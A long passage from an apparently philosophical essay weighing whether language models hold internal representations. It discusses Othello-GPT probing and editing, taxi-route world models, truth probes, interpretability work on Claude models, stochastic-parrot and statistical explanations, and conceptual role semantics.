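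In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without showing it a board or any rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time in new games, up from under 7% before training.

Othello has four possible opening moves. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 20 million games that never began with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. On games from the full tree, the copy's top prediction was still legal 99.98% of the time, so it cannot have been looking up memorised games. But different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, as Li and colleagues point out, so some of the positions may have appeared in training.

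Linear probes trained to classify each board square as black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong, only slightly better than the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong. A more powerful probe might be computing the board position itself instead of reading it from the network, but these probes got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so training had made the position much easier to decode.

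Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these labels swap every turn. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. The earlier probes had missed information that was present in a simple form, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

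Both teams also edited the model's vectors. Li and colleagues adjusted them in small steps until their probe reported a different disc on one square. They had to repeat the edit in later layers, because the model otherwise used unedited vectors and partly restored the original board state. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the vectors.

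To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board. If there were eight, for example, they took the model's eight most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. The table compares the average number of errors with and without the edit, both scored against the altered board.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
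|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a square, position reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a square, position unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable positions provide the strongest evidence. No legal game leads to them, so no list of moves in the training data could have shown the model what comes next, yet its predictions still followed the rules for the altered board. A defender of the distributional account could reply that the model learned what each part of the board permits and combined that information. That may well be true, but this explanation refers to parts of a board, even though the training data contained only moves.

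The result does not seem to depend on one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

### Rules of thumb and impossible streets

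Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb that each cover a small area. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one unit responds by pushing the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule does not apply anywhere else on the board, and later layers have to correct its mistakes. The researchers could not rule out that the model also uses a single compact method.

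Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the right board, perhaps because most empty squares are legal moves by then and a shortcut is enough. However, editing the model's internal board state still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors.

These findings concern how the model computes the board state and how much it relies on that state. They do not show that the state fails to represent the board, just as a doctor who reaches a diagnosis by rules of thumb still has a belief about what is wrong with the patient. The model may also have to use rules of thumb. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers, one for each move of a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight.

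Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a more serious challenge in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They argue that getting the next step right is weak evidence of a world model. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are so rarely full. Othello-GPT's accuracy is stronger evidence, since its untrained version was nearly always wrong. But the editing experiments also scored only the next move, so they do not show that the model's play would stay consistent with the altered board over several moves.

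Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The models gave a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and their internal states appeared to encode the taxi's location. The researchers then checked whether the models' outputs were consistent with a single street map. If two routes end at the same corner, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different corners, it should allow some continuation after one but not the other.

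When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' outputs, it bore little resemblance to Manhattan and included streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning also failed when they added detours. The researchers found incoherence in models trained on Othello and logic puzzles too.

If representations can be wrong, the impossible streets might be errors in the model's map, so they don't show that it has no map. The model's failure with detours is harder to explain away, because Yetman's conditions for representation require robust behaviour. Yetman allows that robustness depends on the task and the environment, so a state could still represent the taxi's location on ordinary rides. That wouldn't show that the model represents the street plan of Manhattan.

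### Probes that seem to find truth

Some researchers have looked for an internal state that represents truth. If a model had one, we might be able to tell when it was printing something it represented as false. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the internal states of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using six sets of true and false statements. Yetman reports that the probes' accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 97.3%. But accuracy fell sharply when they were tested on negated versions of the same statements, and some probes did worse than chance.

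A score below chance means that a probe systematically gets the answers backwards. For example, suppose a probe responds to whether the words in a sentence usually occur together. It will classify "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Berlin is the capital of France" as false. Adding "not" barely changes which words occur together, so the probe will give the same answers for the negated sentences and get both wrong. Millière and Buckner suggest that the real probes may have found a feature like whether a sentence is a simple, positive one of the kind that appears on Wikipedia. Here word patterns explain the results better than representation does.

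Yetman replies that a state can carry information about truth through something that correlates with it. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but they still carry information about objects. This is a fair defence of probes as detectors of information. However, the brain also uses those signals to deal with objects, and the probe's score gives us no reason to think that LLaMA uses the state to deal with truth. LLaMA might still track truth in another state, since a failed probe counts only against the feature it found.

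### Evidence from deployed models

Othello-GPT is a small network trained on one game, so its results don't show that a commercial chatbot has similar states. Researchers have since run comparable tests on deployed models. In 2024 a team studied Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier model from Anthropic, with sparse autoencoders, which Engels and colleagues used to find the circles of weekdays and months. This method doesn't require a list of features to look for. As Yetman recounts, one of the recurring components was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it would not have before and even identified itself as the bridge. When they turned up a component for brain science, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science.

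Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2025 research in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced whole chains of such components in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another production model. When the model wrote poetry, components for a rhyming word became active before it began the line that would end with that word. When it answered multi-step questions, it combined separately stored facts. The same core components were active for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese, while separate components produced the words in each language.

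Unlike the Othello experiments, these results come from a general-purpose model and show states combining over several steps, whereas a single edit shows only that one state matters. The components shared between languages also make it harder to argue that a state merely stands for an English word and its usual neighbours. But texts in different languages describe many of the same things, so the shared components could come from patterns in text that are common to those languages.

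In 2026 Karvonen and colleagues reported activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The oracles handled questions far from their training data and could detect undesirable behaviour that later training had introduced. Goldstein and Levinstein think that sparse autoencoders and activation oracles partly answer the worry that a probe may find information the model never uses. Their answer is more convincing for sparse autoencoders, especially when researchers follow up by editing the internal states. An oracle is itself a language model, so it may infer things from the internal states that the original model never inferred.

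The experiments on deployed models also mostly don't address error. Claude wrongly identified itself as a bridge, but the researchers caused that mistake. The agreement test depends on mistakes that a model makes on its own, and the equivalent here would be answering the France prompt with, for example, "Lyon".

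## Whether word statistics can do all the explaining

Suppose a model answers "Lyon", and someone says the mistake is "just statistics". This could mean that the model retrieved the answer from stored text or assembled it from stored pieces. It could also mean that the model gave "Lyon" a high probability based on what it had learned, or that everything inside the model, including whatever led to "Lyon", comes from patterns in its training text. These are claims about storage, probability and origin, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, everything in a model could come from text without the model storing any of the sentences it prints.

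### The case for doing without representation

Bender and Gebru (2021) gave the sceptical view its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means involving chance). They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how the forms combine but not what they mean. They conclude that its text cannot rest on a model of the world or of the reader, mainly because the model receives only the forms of words and its training never involves sharing thoughts with a listener. They argue that the text seems coherent because people automatically look for a speaker's beliefs and intentions behind any words in a language they know.

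Barenholtz draws a bolder conclusion about language itself in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*. He imagines archaeologists who cannot read a set of clay tablets but have an algorithm that derives the right side of each tablet from the left. He argues that language models have shown that ordinary language is "self-predicting" in the same way. An embedding places "red" near "orange", "blood" and "stop", but he says there is "no content at the address".

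The tablets example can also support an argument against him. Suppose the tablets record eclipses, with earlier dates on the left and later ones on the right. An algorithm that derives one side from the other might work by calculating the moon's cycle, even if the person who found the algorithm saw only squiggles. So we can't tell what happens inside a system that predicts text just from knowing that text is enough to predict text.

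*Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) adopts a similar position from the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as "the totality of all that is said and written". For Mańczak, a grammatical rule is just a frequent pattern and an exception is a rare one. He also wanted linguists to test an analysis by using it to rebuild what they had analysed, as chemists confirmed the composition of water by making it from hydrogen and oxygen. Borchmann argues that language models pass this test and that theories of innate grammar never did.

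But Borchmann does not explain everything by frequency. Older programs that counted short sequences of words found nothing in common between "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs". Language models can treat the two sentences as analogous because they work with learned vectors. By Mańczak's own test, then, counting word sequences was not enough to rebuild language, and an explanation has to include what the vectors do.

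Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, makes the most careful case for explaining model behaviour by word statistics alone. She proposes that a system understands meaning only if what its states mean causally explains how it works, which she calls the Functioning Criterion. She grants that the vector for "Cambodia" carries information about Cambodia, because it correlates with facts about the country. But if co-occurrence correlates with meaning, as the distributional hypothesis implies, a system that responds only to co-occurrence will look as if it responds to meaning. Titus calls the explanation by co-occurrence alone the Statistical Hypothesis. She argues that, since everyone already agrees that models respond to co-occurrence, we should prefer this simpler explanation if it is enough to explain their behaviour.

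Her best example is a well-known problem about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student. People tend to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia got the same result from word2vec and two similar systems. He averaged the vectors for the words in the description, did the same for each possible answer, and chose the answer whose average had the highest cosine with the description's.

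An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose the description has the vector (1, 0), "feminist" has (0.8, 0.6), and "bank" and "teller" both have (0, 1). If we average the word vectors in each answer, "bank teller" has a cosine of 0 with the description, and "feminist bank teller", at about (0.27, 0.87), has a cosine of 0.29. Adding "feminist" moves the answer towards the description, although it makes the answer logically less likely. We can explain this result without saying that any vector stands for feminists.

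The explanation succeeds because we know every step, from the word counts to the vectors, the averages and the cosines. Titus extends it to GPT-3's summaries, where we know much less. Articles signal their main points with repeated terms, opening sentences and phrases such as "I will argue that", so a model could write a passable summary by following these cues. If it does, its summaries should go wrong when the cues mislead, such as when an article opens by quoting an opponent at length. Titus also points out that models often summarised obscure papers badly, but she was writing in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since.

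### Stored conversations and stitched fragments

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations by looking them up. Its programmers have listed every sensible exchange up to a certain length, and at each turn the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the next line. Block argued that the machine was a counterexample to Turing's test because it could talk intelligently without being intelligent. If he was right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

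Nobody could build such a machine. Even if only ten tokens were sensible at each step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Millière and Buckner cite studies from 2025 showing that real models memorise some passages word for word. The studies also show that models have a limited capacity for memorising and produce text that is not in their training data.

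This rules out Block's machine, but not necessarily the stochastic parrot, since stitching old fragments together also produces new text. Whether models are parrots in this sense depends on how long the fragments have to be. If a fragment can be a single token, then all text, including human writing, is stitched together from fragments. If fragments have to be longer, a parrot should fail whenever success requires a connection that none of them contains. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that tested this. Researchers trained models only on text where subjects stood next to their verbs, and the models still chose the right verb in new sentences where many words separated the two.

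A subtler version of the storage claim treats the model as a compressed copy of its training data. In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web, meaning that it keeps the gist of the text but not the exact words. Yetman replies that compression may be how a model forms representations, so the comparison is not evidence against representation. For example, a procedure for multiplying can give the answer to 13 × 12, which is missing from a table that stops at 12 × 12, and it takes up less space than a very large table. A model under pressure to compress might therefore learn general procedures instead of just storing a blurry copy of the text.

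### Rotated colours

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, designed an experiment in which memorised text should not help. They used RGB codes, which describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, so that (255, 0, 0) is red. Their prompt to GPT-3 listed the codes and names of six basic colours and 57 shades near one of them, such as red. GPT-3 then had to name the colours for codes from other parts of the range, such as shades of blue.

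Tables of these codes are common on the web, so the model might have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated all the colours around a fixed axis by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This gave the names new codes but kept the distances between colours the same. They compare the task to being lost in the woods, where if someone points east and says it is north, you will infer that south is to the west. As a further control, they shuffled the names at random, which destroyed the relations between colours.

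They ran similar tests with words for directions. The prompt contained grids of zeros with a single 1, labelled "north" or "east" according to where the 1 was, and GPT-3 had to label grids with the 1 in the south or west. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of GPT-3's three most probable answers was right.

| | Colours | Compass directions | Spatial terms such as "left" |
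|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 34% | 60% | 64% |
| **Rotated** | 36% | 61% | 65% |
| **Shuffled** | 13% | 9% | 21% |

GPT-3 did as well with rotated codes as with real ones, so it cannot have depended on memorised pairs of codes and names. It did much worse when the relations between colours were removed. The largest GPT-2 model gained almost nothing from those relations, with scores of 19%, 18% and 16% for colours.

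The results don't justify concluding that GPT-3 had learned a representation of the structure of colour space, which Yetman considers a natural conclusion. One reason is that the scoring was more generous than the exact match Yetman describes, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". A simple rule would therefore do fairly well. The prompt always includes the code for blue, so a model could find the example with the closest numbers and repeat its name, answering "blue" for navy blue. This rule would work equally well after rotation and would fail after shuffling. Patel and Pavlick concede that a rough sense of which numbers are close together, which a model can learn from text, may be enough to tell the colours apart.

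The rule cannot explain everything, because the same trend appeared, with lower scores, when only exact answers counted. A model that just repeats names from the prompt will never produce "navy blue" if the prompt does not contain it. GPT-3 probably used some of what it had learned about how colour names relate to each other, but the experiment does not show how much.

### What the probabilities leave out

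The claim that a model prints what is probable is ambiguous. It may refer to the probabilities that the model itself calculates. In that sense it is true but explains little, because those probabilities are what we wanted to explain. If a model printed "Lyon" because it gave "Lyon" a high probability, we still need to know why it gave "Lyon" that probability. Random sampling does not explain this either, since it only chooses among tokens that the model has already scored.

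Yetman finds a similar ambiguity in calling a model a stochastic parrot. The phrase could describe the model's task, which is to produce tokens that fit how words combine in text, or its algorithm, which would be to draw at random from a table of stored combinations. Only the claim about the algorithm conflicts with the view that models use representations.

Alternatively, the probabilities may be frequencies in the training text. We could then calculate the probability of "are" after "The keys to the lighthouse" by counting:

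$$P(\text{are} \mid \text{The keys to the lighthouse}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{The keys to the lighthouse are})}{\text{count}(\text{The keys to the lighthouse})}$$

If nobody has ever written "The keys to the lighthouse", both counts are zero and the fraction is undefined. The linguist Noam Chomsky made a related point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. Almost certainly, neither sequence had occurred in English before, so a simple count could not separate them, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. The example has since been quoted too often to work as it stands. Millière and Buckner report that current language models are sensitive to grammatical structure of this kind, which simple counts of whole sentences could not detect.

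We have to estimate the probability of a new phrase from phrases that people have already written, and the text does not determine which ones to use. Suppose the new phrase starts with "The keys to the lighthouse", and that in some collection of text "lighthouse" comes before "is" 90 times and before "are" 10 times. A program that uses only the last word will give "is" a probability of 0.9. Suppose also that when "keys" is the subject, the verb is "are" 95 times and "is" 5 times. A program that uses the subject will give "are" a probability of 0.95. Both programs follow the frequencies in the same text exactly, but only the second gets the verb right. To explain why, we have to say that it keeps track of the subject, and the agreement experiments tested language models for a state that does this.

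A more sophisticated sceptical view, which Millière and Buckner describe as interpolation, has the same problem. On this view, models do well on cases that are similar enough to their training examples and badly on others. There is good evidence for this, since small changes in the wording of a task can make a model's performance collapse. But phrases can be similar in different ways. "The keys to the lighthouse" has the same last word as "the lighthouse" and the same main noun as "the keys". We can't tell which similarity will affect the model's answer without knowing how the model processes the phrase.

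### Where a state came from and what it does now

The claim about origin has the best support. Everything a text-only model learns in pretraining comes from text, and for word embeddings there is a proof that the circular arrangement of the months follows from co-occurrence counts. But even when we know why a mechanism exists, we may still not know what it does.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a man presses a switch and the hall light comes on, the press is the triggering cause. The electrician's work years earlier is a structuring cause, because it explains why that switch turns on the hall light and not the kitchen light. Similarly, a prompt triggers a model's output, and training on text explains why that prompt leads to that output. We still have to examine the model's internals to find out how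 it gets from the prompt to the output, just as we would have to examine the wiring between the switch and the light.

Similar patterns in text presumably produced the circle of months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but only Mistral could use it to add months to a date. States with the same kind of origin can therefore have different uses in different models, or perhaps no use.

Titus sometimes infers what language models do from how they were trained. She argues that developers optimise models to predict words from other words, so the most straightforward interpretation is that models respond to facts about where words occur. This inference is risky because the same reasoning would give the wrong answer about eyes. Natural selection favoured eyes because animals that had them left more offspring, but eyes respond to light, not to numbers of offspring.

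Titus does consider the possibility that training for prediction has led models to respond to meaning. As evidence, she discusses a 2021 study of BERT, a Google language model, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. They wrote down a causal model of how a system might perform a language task, looked for matching parts in BERT, and changed those parts to see whether the output changed as predicted. Titus objects that this version of BERT had received extra training on hand-labelled sentences to make it detect the relevant structure. This is a good reason not to generalise from the study to models trained only on prediction.

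She also objects that the study did not rule out a rival causal model based on word co-occurrence. The objection is reasonable, but the rival model should meet the same standard, and no one can test it until someone writes it down and derives its predictions.

Dretske's distinction also makes it harder to leave content out of the explanation. He thought that learning connects an internal state to a movement because of what the state indicates. If training strengthened a state because it indicated a plural subject, we cannot fully explain the state's origin without mentioning what it indicated. A defender of the statistical view could reply that training strengthened the state because it indicated that a plural verb would probably come next. Both descriptions fit the same training history, so even a complete account of a state's origin may not settle what the state is about.

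### Same outputs, different causes

Titus cannot ignore a model's internal structure, as a behaviourist could, by arguing that two systems that always produce the same outputs do not need different explanations. She agrees that different internal structures can produce the same behaviour, and calls this one of the main lessons of the criticism of behaviourism. Her Statistical Hypothesis is itself a claim about what happens inside a model.

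Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives an example of why internal differences matter. In 2019, researchers found that a program that correctly labelled pictures of horses was responding to a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so its answers could not show whether it was detecting horses or watermarks. But a program that detects watermarks will miss a horse in a picture without one, and may label a watermarked picture of a boat as a horse.

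The behaviourist can reply that these two strategies do produce different outputs, and that we only needed to test more pictures. A harder case is a pair of systems that give the same output for every possible input. The British philosopher Gareth Evans described such a pair in 1981. A small language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences such as "Ada sleeps". One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately, so she has 100 pieces of knowledge. Another has learned the 20 words and combines them, and understands the same sentences. But if an injury destroys one piece of knowledge, the first speaker loses one sentence, while the second loses all ten sentences that contain a particular word. Even if the behaviourist counts injuries as further inputs, he can't predict their effects without knowing how each speaker's knowledge is organised.

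In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies used this idea to define tacit knowledge, and Budding applies his account to language models. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule. It has explicit knowledge if it stores a statement of the rule and consults it. It has tacit knowledge if it stores no such statement but has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and helps cause its outputs. Davies thought that neural networks did not meet his conditions for tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that transformers can.

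One of Budding's examples is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited individual facts inside a language model. As Budding describes it, they changed the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had stored every sentence about the tower separately, changing one should not have affected the others.

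This answers the behaviourist well, but Titus less well. One sentence about the Brandenburg Gate does not show how far the change spread. The result suggests that several outputs have a shared cause, but that cause could be an association between the words "Eiffel Tower" and "Berlin". One of Davies's conditions is that we can describe the system's states by their meaning. If we could describe them equally well by word associations, meeting that condition would not show that the meaning explains anything.

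### From new cases to representation

Yetman argues for representation partly by elimination. Look-up tables cannot handle inputs they do not contain, but language models can, and Yetman sees no other serious alternative to representation. Othello-GPT and the rotated colours are the main evidence.

Yetman's argument has a gap because finite state automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no separate memory, can generalise. Yetman treats them as equivalent to look-up tables and takes both to be limited to inputs they have already received. But a machine with two states that switches state each time it reads a 1 can detect whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s, without storing a list of strings. Showing that this machine is not a look-up table does not settle whether its states represent anything.

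Yetman accepts that success on new cases does not prove representation, and gives the example of a driver, Maha, whose partner asks her to collect the children from school on her way home from work. She has never driven from work to the school, but she brings the children home. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road in turn, or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn" that happens to lead to the school from anywhere. Failing to collect them would not have shown that she had no map either, because roadworks might have blocked the way.

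In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that it often relied on whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. By this rule, "The lawyer thanked the doctor" follows from "The doctor thanked the lawyer". The rule worked on common test questions, but BERT did badly on questions the researchers had designed to make the rule fail.

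Yetman suggests that such a rule might still involve representation. If BERT had a state that carried information about shared words, and used that state to answer ordinary questions reliably, the state could meet the four conditions. But it would represent the overlap between two sentences, not that one follows from the other.

Titus could accept that a model has a state that stands for word overlap. She denies that the meanings of words explain how models work, but such a state is about words, not their meanings. Yetman leaves open whether models represent the world or only features of text. Yetman could therefore be right that models use representations, and Titus could be right about what models respond to. That would still count against explaining outputs without any representation.

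### What an explanation without content has to predict

An explanation that never mentions content should predict which new cases the model will get right, which mistakes will occur together, and what else will change when researchers edit an internal state. It is not enough to find, after the fact, some pattern in the text that fits the model's output.

The Eiffel Tower could provide a test. Texts about the tower often mention "Gustave", the first name of the engineer whose company built it, but rarely mention what language the ticket sellers speak. Only the ticket sellers' language depends on where the tower is. If researchers have changed a state that represents the tower's location, the model should now predict that the ticket sellers speak German and should still name Gustave Eiffel as the engineer. If the edit has only weakened the links between the tower's name and the words that usually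 appear near it, "Gustave" should become less probable, and the model's prediction of the ticket sellers' language should hardly change.

A defender of word statistics could propose a richer pattern. Texts about attractions in Berlin often mention German, so a model that has learned which words tend to appear with which places would also name German as the ticket sellers' language. This may well be the right explanation. But to make predictions with it, the defender has to specify which words change with the tower's location and which do not. The defender is then separating facts that depend on the location from facts that don't, just as an explanation in terms of content would.

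It is then less clear that the statistical explanation is simpler. Titus counts it as simpler because it uses only one kind of property, which everyone already accepts. Yetman looks instead at how many cases one explanation can cover, and borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points. We could explain each journey by the activity of nerves and muscles, but the explanation would be different every time. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, a single explanation covers all the journeys.

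By this standard, neither kind of explanation is always simpler. For the Linda problem, averages and cosines explain the answer completely, and saying that a vector stands for feminists would add nothing. For a model that answers "Lyon", the simpler explanation depends on what else the model gets wrong. If it answers "Lyon" only because the word often occurs near "France" and "city", it should still name the Seine as the river that runs through the French capital, because people have written that so often. If it names the Rhône instead, and changing one state corrects both answers, the simplest explanation is that the state stood for the wrong city.

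## Whether a word's place in a structure gives it meaning

To say that a state inside a model stood for the wrong city, we first need a reason to think it stood for any city. On a structural account, that reason would come from the state's relations to other states. The best-known such account is conceptual role semantics. Philosophers developed it for human minds, and in 2022 a psychologist and an AI researcher applied it to language models.

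### Roles inside a mind

The philosopher Ned Block, who defends conceptual role semantics, describes it in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997) as the theory that a representation's meaning is the part it plays in a person's perception, thought and decisions. The theory extends Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. It counts how people use a symbol in conversation, but also what the symbol does inside a brain or a computer and what it would do in circumstances that never arise.

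The theory that a word's place in a structure gives it meaning works well for words that we cannot define one at a time. Students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, rather than from definitions in words they already know. It also works well for "and". A speaker means "and" by a word if she finds it compelling to infer "It is cold and wet" from "It is cold" and "It is wet", and to infer each short sentence from the long one.

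Only some of a thought's causes and effects belong to its conceptual role. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), Block compares conceptual role with the culinary role of herring. Herring may occasionally amuse penguins, but this is not part of their culinary role because it has nothing to do with human dining. Similarly, a gloomy thought might weaken someone's immune system, but this effect is not part of the thought's meaning.

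Putnam's Twin Earth challenges any theory of this kind. The lakes there contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A woman on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth make the same inferences with "water", yet they refer to different liquids. Block responds by dividing meaning into two factors. One is the word's role inside the head, which the two women share, and the other is its relation to things outside, which a causal theory might explain. Gilbert Harman, another defender, prefers a single factor and counts things outside the head as part of a word's role, so the liquid a woman drinks is part of the role of her word "water".

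### Postage stamps and internal states

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) respond to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In it, an octopus learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people, but has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out. Bender and Koller concluded that nothing can learn meaning from text alone.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that this assumes meaning depends on reference. We understand "aphid-sized accordion", although there is no such thing. We also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could be one. A stamp might be a barcode, a sheet of clear glass or, for intelligent ants, a pheromone. These things would be stamps roughly because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters to get the letters delivered. A system that has learned how "stamp" relates to "pay",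 "letter" and "deliver" therefore has part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's role, so the octopus lacks only part of the meaning of "coconut".

They define these roles over a system's "internal representational states", so they argue that we can work out what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training text or training objective. Their view drops reference as a requirement but keeps representation, so it does not support explaining a model's outputs without representation.

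A structural account can also do without representation. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, recommend the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferential semantics, which grounds meaning in norms and inferences among language users. If Ada tells her friends that she lives in Paris, they may hold her to the claim that she lives in France. This account could explain what a printed sentence commits its user to, but not what happened inside the model to produce it.

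### When every link counts

If a word's meaning lies in its links with other words, a change to any link might change every meaning. Philosophers call this consequence holism. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (1996), Block describes a person who accepts "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. She now draws different inferences from the sentence, so its meaning for her has changed. On this view, nobody can change her mind about a claim, and no two people can disagree about one. Researchers who edited a model to answer "Paris" instead of "Lyon" would have given all of the model's words new meanings rather than corrected a mistake.

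One way to avoid this problem is to count only some inferences as part of a word's meaning, but it is hard to say which. The inference from "tiger" to "animal" seems to be part of the meaning of "tiger", while the inference to "dangerous" does not. Block objects that if we keep only inferences that hold by definition, we lose the one from "cat" to "can probably purr", and "cat" ends up with the same meaning as "dog".

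David Lewis proposed a looser definition. Suppose three inferences are closely tied to "if". A word could count as meaning "if" when it supports any two of them. Two people can then disagree about the third and still mean the same thing by the word. But more than one relation may fit this definition.

Block would replace the choice between same and different meaning with degrees of similarity, but he conceded in 1996 that nobody had said what the dimensions of similarity were. Language models provide at least a candidate, the pattern of cosines between word vectors. We can compare this pattern across two separately trained models by checking, for example, whether "cat" is much closer to "dog" than to "car" in each. We cannot directly compare their vectors for "cat", because the numbers have no common scale or direction. Correcting one fact would normally change the pattern only slightly.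 Cosines are a crude measure of role, since "hot" and "cold" have a high cosine despite being opposites, but they show that someone can accept holism and still make sense of small changes in meaning.

### Association and inference

Only links that contribute to reasoning belong to a word's conceptual role, and language models learn many links that do not. For example, "Knock, knock" makes "Who's there?" extremely probable, but "Who's there?" does not follow from it. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye make a version of this point in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, where they argue that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are only about correlations between tokens.

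Conceptual roles and probabilities are not always so far apart. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed in 1977 that two sentences A and B have the same role for a person if, for every other sentence C,

$$P(A \mid C) = P(B \mid C)$$

Suppose a man does not know that Clark Kent is Superman. Given "Superman has just crossed the sky", he is almost certain that Superman flies, but not that Clark Kent does. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" therefore have different roles for him, although the names refer to the same person. Field's probabilities measure how strongly someone believes one sentence given another, while a language model's probabilities concern which token comes next.

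Block's treatment of "if" suggests a way to tell inference from association. A system that accepts "If Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal" and "Felix is a cat" should tend to produce "Felix is an animal". If it accepts the same conditional and "Felix is not an animal", it should tend to produce "Felix is not a cat". A bare association between "cat" and "animal" could produce the first result but would not reliably produce the second, because the association is the same with or without "not".

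Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes two models trained on the same text that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the link between "slams" and "door", and the other on an accidental link between "Benny" and "door". We could distinguish them by changing the name or the verb. The example supports Piantadosi and Hill's claim that the training text does not settle which roles a model has learned.

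Their answer to the objection is that human reasoning produced the text, so the text carries evidence of that reasoning. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. This, together with models' limited capacity for memorising, gives good reason to think that some of a model's links work as inferences. The same model may still complete knock-knock jokes by habit, so we have to test each link separately.

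### "And" in an electrical panel

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are willing to grant that conceptual role semantics is right about "and", and that a model's use of the word follows the rules. They still deny that the model means anything by it. Their reason is that an electrical component called an AND gate has the same structure:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
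| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high works like "and" if a high voltage stands for "true". But the voltages might also control a light in an electrical panel and stand for nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a word with this structure means "and" only if the sentences it joins can be true or false.

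The table fits "or" as well as "and". If we let a low voltage stand for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the same component computes "or". Adding components for "or" and "not" does not remove the ambiguity, because swapping "true" with "false" turns every "and" into "or" and every "or" into "and", leaves "not" unchanged, and so preserves the structure of the whole system. Something outside the system, such as people's practice of asserting what they believe, has to settle which voltage stands for "true".

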